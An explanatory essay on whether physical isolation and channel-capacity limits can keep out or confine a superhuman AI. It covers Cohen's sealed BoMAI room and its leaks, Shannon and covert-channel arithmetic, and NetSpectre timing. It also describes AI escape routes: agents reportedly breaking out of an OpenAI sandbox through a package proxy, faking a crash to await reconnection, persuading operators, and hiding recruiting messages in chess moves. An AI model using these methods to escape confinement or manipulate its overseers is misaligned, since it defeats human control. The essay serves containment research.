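# Can Physical Limits on a Computer's Channels Keep Out a Superhuman Hacker?

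## What the superhuman hacker argument claims, and the terms needed to test it

A superhuman hacker is a hypothetical attacker, usually an artificial intelligence (AI), that is far better than any human at finding and using weaknesses in computer systems. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that nobody should trust any computer system to withstand such an attacker, because clever people keep finding new kinds of attack and a cleverer mind would find more. Others reply that a computer is a physical object connected to the rest of the world by a limited number of physical paths, and that engineers can measure, shield or cut each of them. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to test a dangerous program on an isolated machine or keeps a valuable secret on a computer that never goes online.

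### The argument

Much of the case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. A dialogue made from the book's discarded drafts presents the argument as a quiz show in which the host asks two contestants what a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) could do. The sceptic tends to answer that the feat is impossible, while the other contestant, a veteran who knows computer security, tends to bet that it is possible.

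The host asks the sceptic three questions. The first is whether a superintelligence could read a secret key off a device by filming its power light. The second is whether a program could write to a part of memory that it has been mathematically proven never to touch. The third is whether software could signal to the outside from a computer stripped down to processor, memory and a minimal motherboard. The host answers yes each time, citing human researchers who had already filmed such a light, corrupted memory just by accessing it in the right pattern, and turned memory traffic into a radio signal. By the third question the sceptic guesses correctly, but doesn't know how it is done.

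Written out as steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Competent people have repeatedly judged an attack impossible, and then somebody carried it out.
2. The people who carried it out were only human, with human limits on time and ideas.
3. A better mind, searching the same possibilities faster and more widely, would find what they found and presumably more.
4. So a defender who cannot think of a way into a system has learned very little about whether a superhuman hacker could find one.

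Step 4 is a claim about evidence and doesn't say that every system has a way in. The old hand likewise uses the quiz only to criticize the habit of calling something impossible because it sounds hard and no method comes to mind. The conclusion "trust no system" requires a further premise about stakes. *AGI Ruin*, an essay listing reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, includes the premise that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. If a single unnoticed hole is enough to lose everything, and nobody can rule out the hole by thinking hard, then relying on the system is a bad bet even if most such systems are sound. This version of the argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't assume that an attack exists against every machine.

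The record behind step 1 is biased because the host chose questions that researchers had already settled, so the quiz doesn't show how often a clever-sounding attack fails. It is also easy to confuse "this works on some devices" with "this works on the device in front of me". The old hand gives the power-light attack only a ten percent chance of working on a randomly selected device with a secret key and a light. That is alarming for a bank with thousands of card readers, but much less so for someone who has built one machine and left the lights off.

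Step 3 depends on what we think extra intelligence makes possible. *AGI Ruin* points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go suits this kind of learning because its rules are short and complete, and the program could generate as many games as it liked within its own memory. An attacker on hardware, however, needs facts about a particular chip in a particular room. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that continued progress of that kind passes the human level at some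 point.

That seems enough to support the claim that better attackers are coming. But attackers still need to observe the system they are attacking, and this is easier for some than for others. Someone outside can buy the same model of computer and experiment on it for months. A program sealed inside a machine has only what it learned beforehand and what it can measure from inside.

### What even a superintelligence cannot do

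An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) contrasts the two attitudes. Sober thinkers say that nobody can do physically impossible things, however smart they are. The speculators answer with a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans, because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. None of these breaks a law of physics, and the chimpanzee was wrong because it knew few of the things physics allows. The story is a reason to doubt that we know every way into a computer, but not a reason to think that a mind can get in where no way exists.

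The quiz dialogue is a leading statement of the superhuman hacker argument, yet its characters accept that some limits bind any mind at all. Asked whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light, the old hand says no, and the host agrees. One reason is that modern physics treats the speed of light as a limit on all cause and effect. The other is that the Sun is fairly young among the stars that could support life. If civilisations could outrun light, early ones would have claimed the available stars sooner, and creatures like us would expect to find themselves around an even younger star. Readers of the dialogue objected that if life almost never starts, the sky would look empty whatever the speed limit. That objection is reasonable, so the answer rests mainly on the physics.

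The argument also accepts that no superintelligence can make a valid proof invalid. But in the question about forbidden memory, the proof starts from a *hardware model*, a set of assumptions about how chips behave. Software relies on these assumptions, and so does any proof about it. For example, anyone who saves a phone number assumes that the same digits will be there tomorrow. If an attacker can make the chip behave in some other way, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the machine.

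A program can contain every check it needs and still be vulnerable, because an attacker can electrically disturb the memory cells it runs on and change what they hold. Programmers sometimes overlook this too when they argue that software can be made perfectly secure. They say that no mechanical lock is perfect because its parts always have some play, which a lockpick exploits, whereas a program starts out with no ways in. Programmers add those one at a time, and on this view every break-in through software uses some check that a programmer forgot, so enough effort could close every unwanted path. This is at least arguable for flaws in the software itself, but adding the forgotten checks would not stop an attacker from altering the memory.

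So the defender would like to rely on something closer to a physical limit, such as the speed of light, than to the way transistors usually behave. Proponents of the *reply from physics* try to provide this. They argue that a computer and the world affect each other only through a finite set of physical paths: the computer's data links, its power supply, the timing of what it does, and the energy it gives off. Engineers can find these paths, measure how much gets through, and shield or cut them. Intelligence helps an attacker choose what to send along a path, but even a very intelligent attacker cannot send a message through a cable that has been removed. The proponents conclude that intelligence alone cannot defeat a well-sealed system.

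### Terms

A *channel* is any physical path by which something outside a system can affect it or learn about it. A laptop's charging cable is one, because current flows in and someone at the other end can measure how much the laptop draws. A *permitted channel* is one that the designers leave open because the system needs it, like the keypad on a cash machine. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can send something in or get something out. On a phone, these include the touchscreen, charging port, microphone and radios, along with every app that opens messages from strangers.

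A *side channel* is an unintended path by which a system's physical behaviour (time, power, heat, radiation) reveals what it computes. Similarly, a burglar can read the electricity meter on the outside of a house to tell whether the family is away, although it wasn't installed for that purpose. A side channel can also be part of a permitted channel. A website has to answer its visitors, and the time each answer takes gives them information that the site's owners never decided to publish.

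A *covert channel* is a side channel that a sender inside the system uses on purpose to signal to a receiver outside it. A prisoner who taps out messages on a heating pipe is using one. The physical effect may be the same as in an ordinary side channel, but a deliberate sender can help the receiver understand by repeating the message, slowing it down and agreeing on a code in advance.

An *emanation* is energy that a device gives off while working, such as radio waves, light, sound or heat. For example, radio waves from older mobile phones made nearby loudspeakers buzz just before the phones rang. *Fault injection* acts on a device from outside, much like shaking a vending machine until it drops a can. An attacker physically stresses the hardware to cause errors that change stored data or a computation.

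Finally, an *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other systems. A desktop with no network cable and no wireless hardware has one. So do the computers that monitor and control safety systems at operating nuclear power plants, which their operators isolate from outside communications. An air-gapped desktop still has a power cord, a screen and a fan, and its owner may carry a USB stick, so it is a mistake to use "air-gapped" to mean "sealed", as people sometimes do.

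### Keeping an attacker out and keeping something in

"Could a superintelligence break this system?" can mean two things. The superintelligence may be an outside attacker that wants to get in or learn what is inside. Or it may already be running on the machine, where its owners consider it dangerous and are trying to stop it from reaching the outside world. The same physical channels matter in both cases, but for different reasons.

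| Channel | Keeping an outside attacker out | Keeping something in |
|---|---|---|
| Network link or other permitted data path | Usually the main way in, and the only one that reaches an attacker far away | Usually the main way out |
| Light, sound, radio and heat | Matter if the attacker can place a camera, microphone or antenna within range | Matter if anything within range can receive a signal and pass it on |
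| Power supply | The attacker may read the current it carries, or disturb it to cause faults | A program can vary its workload, and so the current, to send a signal |
| Faults in hardware | The attacker stresses the machine from outside, or sends it inputs that stress it | The program stresses its own hardware to get past limits set in software |
| People | The attacker deceives staff into granting access | The program persuades whoever reads its output |

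An outside attacker can sometimes get a secret just by listening, because the machine leaks it in the course of its normal work, but the attacker has little control over how strong or clear the leak is. An attacker inside the machine has far more control, because it chooses what the machine computes and can therefore raise or lower the heat, current or radio noise. However, it needs a receiver outside the machine. In the demonstration with memory traffic, someone had to keep a hacked phone nearby to pick up the signal. A defender who controls the surroundings can take advantage of this by keeping receivers out of range.

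So evidence about one task does not automatically apply to the other. The quiz includes examples of both. Filming a power light is an attack from outside and requires no hostile software on the device. Signalling from the stripped-down computer requires hostile software that is already running, so it does not show how that software would get there. The last question, about what a superintelligence could do to a human mind by talking, concerns keeping something in. For that question, the host appeals to the AI-box experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk someone into releasing it. An attack can also involve both tasks, as when an outsider smuggles a program onto an isolated machine and the defenders then have to keep that program from sending anything back.

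The exotic channels are rarely the first concern for AI systems as companies run them. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the companion material to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers if it can interact with users or the internet. It could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask for help, and it could take control of robots. They mention a language model that brought hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade without trying to. All of this goes through permitted channels, so shielding the server would not stop it.

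Events in 2026 fit that picture. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were working in a sandbox, a walled-off software environment, with access to a go-between server meant only to fetch software packages. They apparently reached the open internet through a flaw in that server or in its settings. OpenAI failed to contain the agents, and Hugging Face failed to keep them out. Some commentators concluded that such tests should run on fully air-gapped machines, with every necessary package copied across beforehand, which would remove the link to the server.

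## The reply from physics, premise by premise

Moving the tests to an air-gapped machine would have closed one path out of OpenAI's sandbox. The reply from physics makes a claim about every path at once, and it rests on four premises:

1. Every influence on a computer, and every leak from one, needs a physical carrier, such as an electric current, a radio wave or a USB stick in somebody's pocket.
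2. The carriers available at ordinary energies (those of an office or a data centre, rather than a particle accelerator) are few, and physicists know them.
3. Engineers can cut each carrier's path into or out of the machine, or hold what it carries below a level that they have measured.
4. What still gets through is too little for any attacker to use, however clever.

If all four premises hold, the calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. A patent examiner can likewise reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the mistake in the drawings, because conservation of energy rules out every such design, including those nobody has thought of yet. A defender who relies on these premises knows how much can cross the boundary of her machine. That is a better reason for confidence than being unable to think of an attack, from which, according to the superhuman hacker argument,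 she learns very little.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since any influence needs a physical carrier. People who worry about undiscovered physics reject premise 2. Experience with real shielding gives some reason to doubt premise 3, because walls, cables and vents let through more than their designers would like. Network attacks are mostly evidence against premise 4. NetSpectre and Hertzbleed read secrets by timing a machine's replies, and network Rowhammer corrupts memory with a stream of packets. All three do more with a link the designers left open than the designers thought possible. Human operators are another reason to doubt premise 4, since a person might do something disastrous after reading one short message.

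A few carriers can still follow many paths. Light is a single carrier, but a data centre has thousands of places where it can get out. Engineers can imagine a closed surface around the whole machine instead of hunting for each path. Anything that leaves must cross that surface, so they only have to work out how much of each carrier gets across.

### Cohen's sealed room

The AI researcher Michael Cohen made a detailed attempt to design such a surface. In 2019 he published a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which introduced a theoretical AI and offered cash prizes for good objections. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe the AI in full in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

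BoMAI works in episodes. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It chooses its text to maximize its total reward in the current episode only. The operator stays shut in a room with the computer. If he asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. By the time its text can affect the outside world, the episode's rewards are already fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them. The room has to keep information in until the episode ends, because otherwise BoMAI might recruit someone outside who could interfere with the room and change its rewards before then.

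Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box with only his clothes. The glass box is inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. A Faraday cage (a conducting shell that blocks radio waves) surrounds the outer concrete box. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. He types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass, and he opens the door by blocking another beam. If the pressure rises in either vacuum while the door is locked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator in it. Cohen and colleagues say he would still run much less risk than a coal miner or an astronaut.

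The reply assumes that information can cross space in only four ways: as waves in matter (such as sound), as packets of matter, as light (which here includes radio), and as gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes, or control any particles he gives off that pass through glass. It concludes that builders could stop him from sending out more than X bits during an episode.

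Sound is the hardest carrier to stop. The vacuums block most of it, but something solid has to hold up the glass box (unless the room is in orbit), and vibrations can travel through the support. A person can't produce enough energy during an episode to make very high frequencies, and very low frequencies can't carry a message before time runs out, so the builders need to deal only with a limited band in between. One part of the support would weaken vibrations in that band, perhaps by cancelling them as some headphones do, and another would add enough random noise to bury what was left. Cohen and colleagues leave the weakening part as an unsolved engineering problem. They also don't say how small X has to be, so their argument supports premise 3 but leaves premise 4 open.

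They quickly rule out the other carriers. Anything the operator threw would have to break the glass, which would set off the explosives, and the Faraday cage blocks light. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, including the room, so in theory the operator could signal by moving around and blocking them in different places, but a typical person blocks only one every few years. Lead on the outer wall could stop muons, particles that would otherwise get through. The gravitational waves from the operator's movements are far too weak to detect.

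### The argument about the room

In an exchange in the comments under his post, Cohen himself raised the problem of whether such a list can be complete. He wrote that if scientists discovered another way to send information, the operators would shut BoMAI down or change the room. If BoMAI discovered it first, nobody outside would know how to pick up its signals.

One critic called the design thorough as engineering but would not trust it with a superintelligence. The critic argued that BoMAI might use an unknown channel to move matter or connect to another channel, even if nobody was listening. The critic also pointed out that the room would contain more than a man and his clothes, since it needed a computer, a power supply, cooling and fresh air, and thought that trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI was a bad idea in general.

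Cohen admitted that his remark about undetectable signals had been hasty, and then dealt with the equipment item by item. The computer and its power supply would sit in the inner concrete wall. Ice on the floor could cool the room, and an oxygen tank could supply the air. A computer can move only its own parts, and the outer vacuum and the cage would block any sound or light it made. The builders could also cap the power it draws, which would limit the strength of any signal it made and therefore the amount of noise needed to drown the signal out. Cohen also rejected the charge that he was trying to outsmart the AI. If he could prove something physically impossible, he was comfortable relying on the AI not finding a way to do it.

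The critic answered that we can prove such a thing only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligence probably understands physics better than we do. For all we know, Alcubierre drives (a speculative way to outrun light by bending space) are possible. Cohen agreed and restated his claim as a probability. He thought it extremely unlikely that the true laws of physics would let an isolated person or computer, with reasonable limits on its total energy and power, send information by a carrier missing from his list. He therefore thought a proof based on the list was still worth having.

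I think Cohen was right about outsmarting, because his restated claim is a bet about what exists in the world. A cleverer AI is more likely to find an extra carrier if one exists, but it can't create one. The critic was right that the result is only a probability, so anyone who thinks a single failure would be fatal still has to ask whether the probability of failure is low enough.

The critic also argued that the box doesn't need to be secure if the AI doesn't want to get out, and that an AI that can't get out doesn't need to be safe, though it won't be very useful. This dilemma doesn't fit BoMAI, which has no reason to want anything outside partly because the room is sealed. But the room is meant to hold information only until the door opens. The operator then leaves with everything BoMAI has told him, and from then on safety depends on BoMAI having had no reason to manipulate him into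 doing harm outside. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps this arrangement. It argues informally that BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, but acknowledges that the algorithm isn't practical.

### New physics and overlooked physics

The critic's "unknown channels" might depend on laws of nature that nobody has discovered, which would make premise 2 false, or they might follow from known laws in a way that the room's designers overlooked. I think the second possibility is much more serious.

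The worry about new laws has some historical support. An engineer who sealed a room in 1850 would have left radio waves off the list, because nobody had predicted them yet. But physicists have since tested in great detail how matter behaves at everyday energies. For an AI to escape through a new carrier, the machine's ordinary electrons and atoms would have to produce it, and ordinary matter outside would have to respond to it. If both effects were strong, experiments should already have shown energy going missing or objects moving for no apparent reason. If they were weak, the carrier would be about as useful as neutrinos are to Cohen's operator. A confined program would also have to discover the new law using only the computer it runs on, without physicists' instruments.

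People often find overlooked consequences of known physics, though. The power light, the corrupted memory and the radio signal in Yudkowsky and Soares's quiz all work by textbook physics. An older forum thread, *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, considers how an AI might escape from a computer with no screen or network connection. One commenter imagined it exploiting unknown physics to copy itself into some other material, and called this magic. A programmer instead expected the builders to discover more ordinary problems, such as an undocumented Bluetooth chip on a motherboard, a wireless mouse adapter whose chip also supported Wi-Fi, or a power supply that could send data to another device on the same wiring.

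Even Cohen's room has gaps of this kind. In the published design, the part of the support that weakens vibrations lies between the glass box and the inner concrete box. That makes sense for the operator, who is inside the glass, but the computer is in the concrete wall on the other side of that part, so its vibrations would bypass it. Cohen replied in the comments that the outer vacuum would stop them, but the inner concrete box also needs a support, which could carry vibrations across the vacuum.

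Gravity is another example. Cohen and colleagues rightly dismiss gravitational waves, but their list of exotic carriers, though careful, omits a person's ordinary gravitational pull, which is easier to detect. This pull changes as the person moves, and no wall blocks it. By Newton's law, an 80 kg person three metres away pulls on an instrument with an acceleration of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. This is less than a ten-billionth of the Earth's pull, but roughly what the best laboratory gravimeters can register if they average for a minute or so. Nobody is likely to put one beside the room, and the operator could send only a very slow message by walking about.

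Now that both gaps are known, builders can fix them by adding a second vibration-damping support across the outer vacuum and keeping strangers with gravimeters away. Measuring at the boundary can also reveal leaks that nobody predicted. A radio receiver outside the cage will pick up a Bluetooth chip's signal even if nobody knew the chip was there. But a hostile program could keep the chip silent during the test. A safer test is to put a strong transmitter inside the shell and measure how much of its signal gets out. Builders have no comparable test for an undiscovered force, because they wouldn't know what to transmit or what to listen for.

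### Three meanings of "bounded"

Defenders of the reply from physics often say that a computer's contact with the world is bounded. This can mean that the system has a limited number of channels, that each channel has a limited *capacity* (the greatest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably), or that inputs can trigger only a limited set of behaviours. A system can be bounded in one of these ways but not in the others.

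| System | Number of channels | Capacity of each | Behaviours that inputs can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box with no output | Few, all unintended | Close to zero | Possibly many, but almost no input arrives |
| Fixed tic-tac-toe machine | Buttons and lights, plus leaks | Low | A short list that anyone can check |
| Server that reads arbitrary traffic | One network link, plus leaks | High, but known | Far too many to check |

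The sealed box relies on low channel capacity for its safety. The program inside may be able to do almost anything a computer can do, but that doesn't matter to people outside as long as almost nothing crosses the shell. In the thread about isolated AI, one participant suggested a lead box at the bottom of the ocean, but added that you might as well not make the AI. Another said the hard part is containing an AI while getting anything useful out of it. The seal also has to last, and one participant pointed out that the AI could fake a crash and wait for someone to connect something to the machine.

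The tic-tac-toe machine is safe because its behaviour is limited. Suppose it looks up each move in a fixed table. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, so there are 3⁹, or 19,683, ways to fill the board, including many that never come up in a real game. A person with a computer can check the machine's reply to every one. If the table is correct, even a superintelligence that plays for years can do no better than draw. But this bound depends on a model of the hardware. Someone who gives the machine an electric shock instead of pressing its buttons might get a move that isn't in the table.

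The server has a single cable, and its owner knows that cable's exact capacity but can't test how the server reacts to every packet that could arrive over it. A packet of 1,500 bytes, an ordinary size on the internet, has 12,000 bits and so 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a number more than 3,600 digits long. If one packet triggers a flaw that lets its sender run their own program, the server will carry out that program's instructions. Slowing the cable down wouldn't help much, because the packet would do the same damage whether it took 12 millionths of a second to arrive, at a billion bits per second, or 12 seconds, at a thousand bits per second.

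Premises 1 to 3 can limit the number of channels and how much each one carries, but premise 4 also depends on what the receiver does with the information. If the capacity is practically zero, the receiver's behavior hardly matters, because no message arrives. If the designers leave a channel open, they have to show separately that nothing an attacker can send through it will cause serious harm.

When the attacker is inside, the receiver may be a person. Someone in the same thread imagined a superintelligent AI that could affect the world only by playing chess against people. If it used every bit efficiently, it might gradually work out what its opponents were like. Then it could encode a message in its moves, offering to help anyone who let it win more often, and an ambitious human might accept. The chessboard is a very narrow channel that allows only certain moves, but this doesn't limit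 what a person might do after reading the message.

### Why the computability result doesn't refute isolation

People sometimes cite a mathematical proof as evidence that no box can hold a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; preprint 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible because of limits on what computers can calculate. The theorem is correct, but it concerns predicting what programs will do.

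The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, for any program and any input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly in every case. For example, a program could check one number after another until it finds an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether one exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

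If we add an instruction at the end that makes the program harm people once it has found its number, the longer program is harmful exactly if the search stops. To tell whether it is dangerous, a checker would have to solve an open problem in mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues generalize this by taking an arbitrary program T with an input I and building a new program that first runs T on I and then harms humans. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will harm humans could also tell whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

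This rules out containment only in the special sense that Alfonseca and colleagues give the word. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A lead box under the ocean stops harmful actions but doesn't meet this definition, because it stops harmless ones too. It also works without any prediction of harm. If the program that searches for an odd perfect number runs inside a sealed box with no output, people outside are safe whether or not such a number exists.

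The proof itself relies on isolation in one step. Alfonseca and colleagues need the added instruction to be the only part of the new program that can hurt anyone, so they assume that running T is harmless, on the grounds that a Turing machine (the idealized computer in Turing's proof) is isolated from the outside world. They introduce the problem by imagining an AI that is already perfectly contained, so that experts can test it and decide whether to let it out. They also accept that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, for instance in a Faraday cage, and object only that this would mean giving up its enormous benefits.

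The theorem does matter to anyone who wants to keep those benefits by leaving a channel open and letting through only what is safe. No program can inspect every possible program and always correctly decide whether running it would do harm. But particular programs can be easy to judge, as the tic-tac-toe machine is. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers already prove useful facts about restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. They don't expect this to work for a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. A checker that sometimes makes mistakes is still possible, and so is one that blocks everything it can't prove safe, though the second would also block some harmless programs.

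## How much a limited channel can carry

Premise 4 of the reply from physics is that whatever still crosses a machine's boundary is too little for any attacker to use. Engineers can calculate the most that a channel will carry, but whether that is too little to use depends on what the attacker wants.

### Shannon's limit

The calculation goes back to 1948, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, added the effect of noise to earlier work on communication by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. For a signal mixed with steady random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

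C = B log₂(1 + P/N)

Here B is the width of the channel's frequency band in hertz, P is the power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise in that band. A telephone line with a band of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. If the noise becomes a million times stronger, the line can still carry about four bits per second.

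Shannon proved that a sender who stays below a channel's capacity can make errors as rare as he likes by choosing a suitable code. He also proved that no code can do this above capacity, so the limit applies to any attacker, however intelligent. Engineers already have codes that come very close to the limit, so a superhuman hacker would gain little by inventing a better one. But the signal power P and the noise power N depend on where the attacker listens and with what equipment. If the attacker finds a spot where the signal is stronger relative to the noise, the channel can carry more than the defender calculated.

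Noise lowers the rate, but even a very noisy channel can carry information. If a messenger answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 49 percent of the time, one answer is nearly worthless, but somebody who asks the same question thousands of times will find that the right answer comes up slightly more often. A channel that flips each bit with probability p has a capacity of 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per bit sent. At 49 percent, this is about 0.0003 bits, or one reliable bit for every 3,500 answers. The capacity is zero only at exactly 50 percent, when the answers are unrelated to the truth.

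Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) applied the same reasoning to programs that share a computer. One program can signal to another by slowing the machine down. With a suitable code, any slowdown, however small, can carry the message reliably, though the rate may be very low.

For very weak signals the formula simplifies. A wider band lets in more noise, so widening it eventually stops helping, and the capacity can't exceed 1.44 P/N₀, where P is the power of the received signal and N₀ is the noise power in each hertz of the band. This is why Cohen wanted to cap the power of the computer in his sealed room. The cap has to be very low, because heat at room temperature produces only about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts of noise per hertz. With so little noise, a receiver that picks up a trillionth of a watt could in principle get about 360 million bits per second. To hold it to one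 bit a day, the builders would have to cut the received signal to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ watts, so it is usually easier to add noise as well.

### Telling two delays apart

An attacker who can reach a server only over a network can still time its replies. Suppose the server replies faster by a small time d when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0. Each reply also picks up random delays on its way (jitter), with a standard deviation of s. If s is much larger than d, the attacker learns almost nothing from a single reply. But if the attacker averages n replies, the random error of the average shrinks to s/√n. The attacker can detect the difference only when this error falls below d, which takes on the order of (s/d)² replies.

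The exact multiple depends on the error rate the attacker will accept. If the delays follow a bell curve and the attacker compares their average with a threshold halfway between the two expected values, about 22 × (s/d)² replies bring the error rate down to one in a hundred. With a difference of 100 nanoseconds and jitter of 10 microseconds, s/d is 100, so the attacker needs about 220,000 replies for each bit. At a thousand replies per second, that takes less than four minutes.

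Measurements in *NetSpectre* (2018) fit the rule well. The researchers tried to tell from a server's reply times whether its processor had a certain value in its cache, a small, fast memory. On one test machine, whether the value was cached changed the reply time by 160 clock cycles, or about 70 nanoseconds at the chip's base clock speed. The jitter on their local network was 15.6 microseconds, about 220 times as large, so the rule predicts about 1.1 million replies per bit, and they used a million. Between two rented machines in Google's cloud, the jitter was 3.4 times as large as on the local network, which should require about 11 times as many replies. They used 20 times as many and got error-free bytes.

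A defender who makes the jitter ten times larger therefore forces the attacker to take a hundred times as many measurements. This mostly makes the attack slower, but better analysis can reduce the number of measurements needed. Network delays don't follow a bell curve, because a packet can arrive very late but can't arrive faster than the cable allows. An attacker can therefore learn more from the shape of the whole distribution than from a plain average. *NetSpectre* compares the distribution's peaks with a simple threshold and suggests that machine learning might reduce the number of measurements further.

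### Keys and terabytes

The NetSpectre attack read roughly 15 or 60 bits an hour on a local network, depending on the method, and 3 bits an hour between cloud machines. The table shows how long it would take to read secrets of different sizes at each rate.

| Secret | At 3 bits an hour | At 15 bits an hour | At 60 bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 85 hours | 17 hours | 4.3 hours |
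| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 7 months | 6 weeks | 11 days |
| Photograph of one megabyte | 300 years | 61 years | 15 years |
| One terabyte | 300 million years | 61 million years | 15 million years |

So a limit on capacity protects bulk data far better than it protects keys. None of these rates would make it practical to copy a terabyte of scientific data through a timing leak, but a thief could steal a signing key from the same machine in a few days.

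The two cases can overlap. Companies often encrypt large files and store them where security is weaker. If the attacker already has a copy of the encrypted terabyte, leaking the 256-bit key is as useful as leaking the file, and takes 4.3 hours instead of 15 million years.

The attacker may not need the whole key. After 200 of its 256 bits have leaked, 2⁵⁶ possibilities remain, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In general, k leaked bits multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most 2ᵏ. If 60 bits of a random 256-bit key leak, that chance is at most one in 2¹⁹⁶, so guessing is still hopeless.

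This suggests that replacing the key often is a simple defence. If the leak carries 60 bits an hour and the owner replaces the key every hour, the attacker gets only 60 bits of each key, too few to recover it. But the new keys have to be independent of the old ones. If the machine derives each key from the same master secret, the attacker will spend the 4.3 hours leaking that secret instead. Some keys are also hard to replace, such as one that a manufacturer has built into millions of devices so that they can recognise genuine updates.

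The table assumes that the attacker copies memory bit by bit. A hostile program inside the machine can do better by reading everything at full speed and sending only what matters. With good compression, a 100-character sentence takes perhaps 150 bits, or two and a half hours at 60 bits an hour. A more intelligent program can choose more valuable information to send, but it can't exceed the channel's capacity.

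### What official evaluators allowed

Governments had to decide how much leakage to tolerate long before anyone attacked a cloud server. Lampson had described a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the *confinement problem*.

Some of the leaks on his list are hard to spot. The service could encode data in its bill, which the service's owner has to see. A strict enough bill format limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The service could also use a rule that stops a program from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens a file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and an accomplice tries to open the same file and notes whether the system refuses. The two sides can use two more files to signal when they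 are ready for the next bit.

Lampson thought that the number of such channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", an early form of the claim that a defender can list them all. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. To block the listed channels, the customer would specify in advance the bill and how the service may load the machine. The operating system would enforce this, for instance by slowing the service down or making pointless disk requests. Since this might be very wasteful, Lampson suggested a less wasteful alternative for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

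The US Department of Defense took up this alternative in 1983 in its criteria for rating secure computers, which people call the Orange Book. To get one of the higher ratings, a manufacturer had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the capacity of each. Ten years later Virgil Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explained the rules and the reasons for them:

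- Above 100 bits per second a covert channel seemed out of place in a secure system, because many older terminals ran at about that speed. A computer that leaks secrets as fast as it normally prints text is hard to call secure.
- Manufacturers should reduce channels to 1 bit per second or less wherever possible. The Orange Book accepted slower ones in most settings because closing them would also slow the computer down for its legitimate users.
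- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record the use of a channel so that administrators can catch the people behind it. Below that, nobody had to do anything.

Gligor admitted that no specific policy justified the figures of 1 and 0.1, and he gave two examples to show that the right figure depends on the data. In the first, a system stores up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the total, and whoever uses it for that long will probably show up in the records. He considered the threat negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour working session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in less than 11 minutes, so he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

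The level that the Orange Book ignored, 0.1 bits per second, is 360 bits an hour, which is higher than every rate in the table of keys and terabytes. A channel at that rate would leak a 256-bit key in 43 minutes. The rules covered covert channels between programs on one computer, so they wouldn't have applied to NetSpectre, but they show how easily a rate that looks reasonable can be too high for keys.

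The guide also shows how evaluators calculated a channel's capacity. On Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of the Unix operating system, a program with access to secrets could add a file to a directory or remove it. A program without that access would then try to delete the directory, which the system refused to do if it wasn't empty. Each bit took about two seconds, for a capacity of 0.512 bits per second. Another pair of programs could signal by filling up the system's table of files, which gave 47.63 bits per second. Gligor told evaluators to calculate such figures as if no other program were running. Other programs create noise that can lower the rate by as much as three quarters, but they may not be running when the attacker uses the channel.

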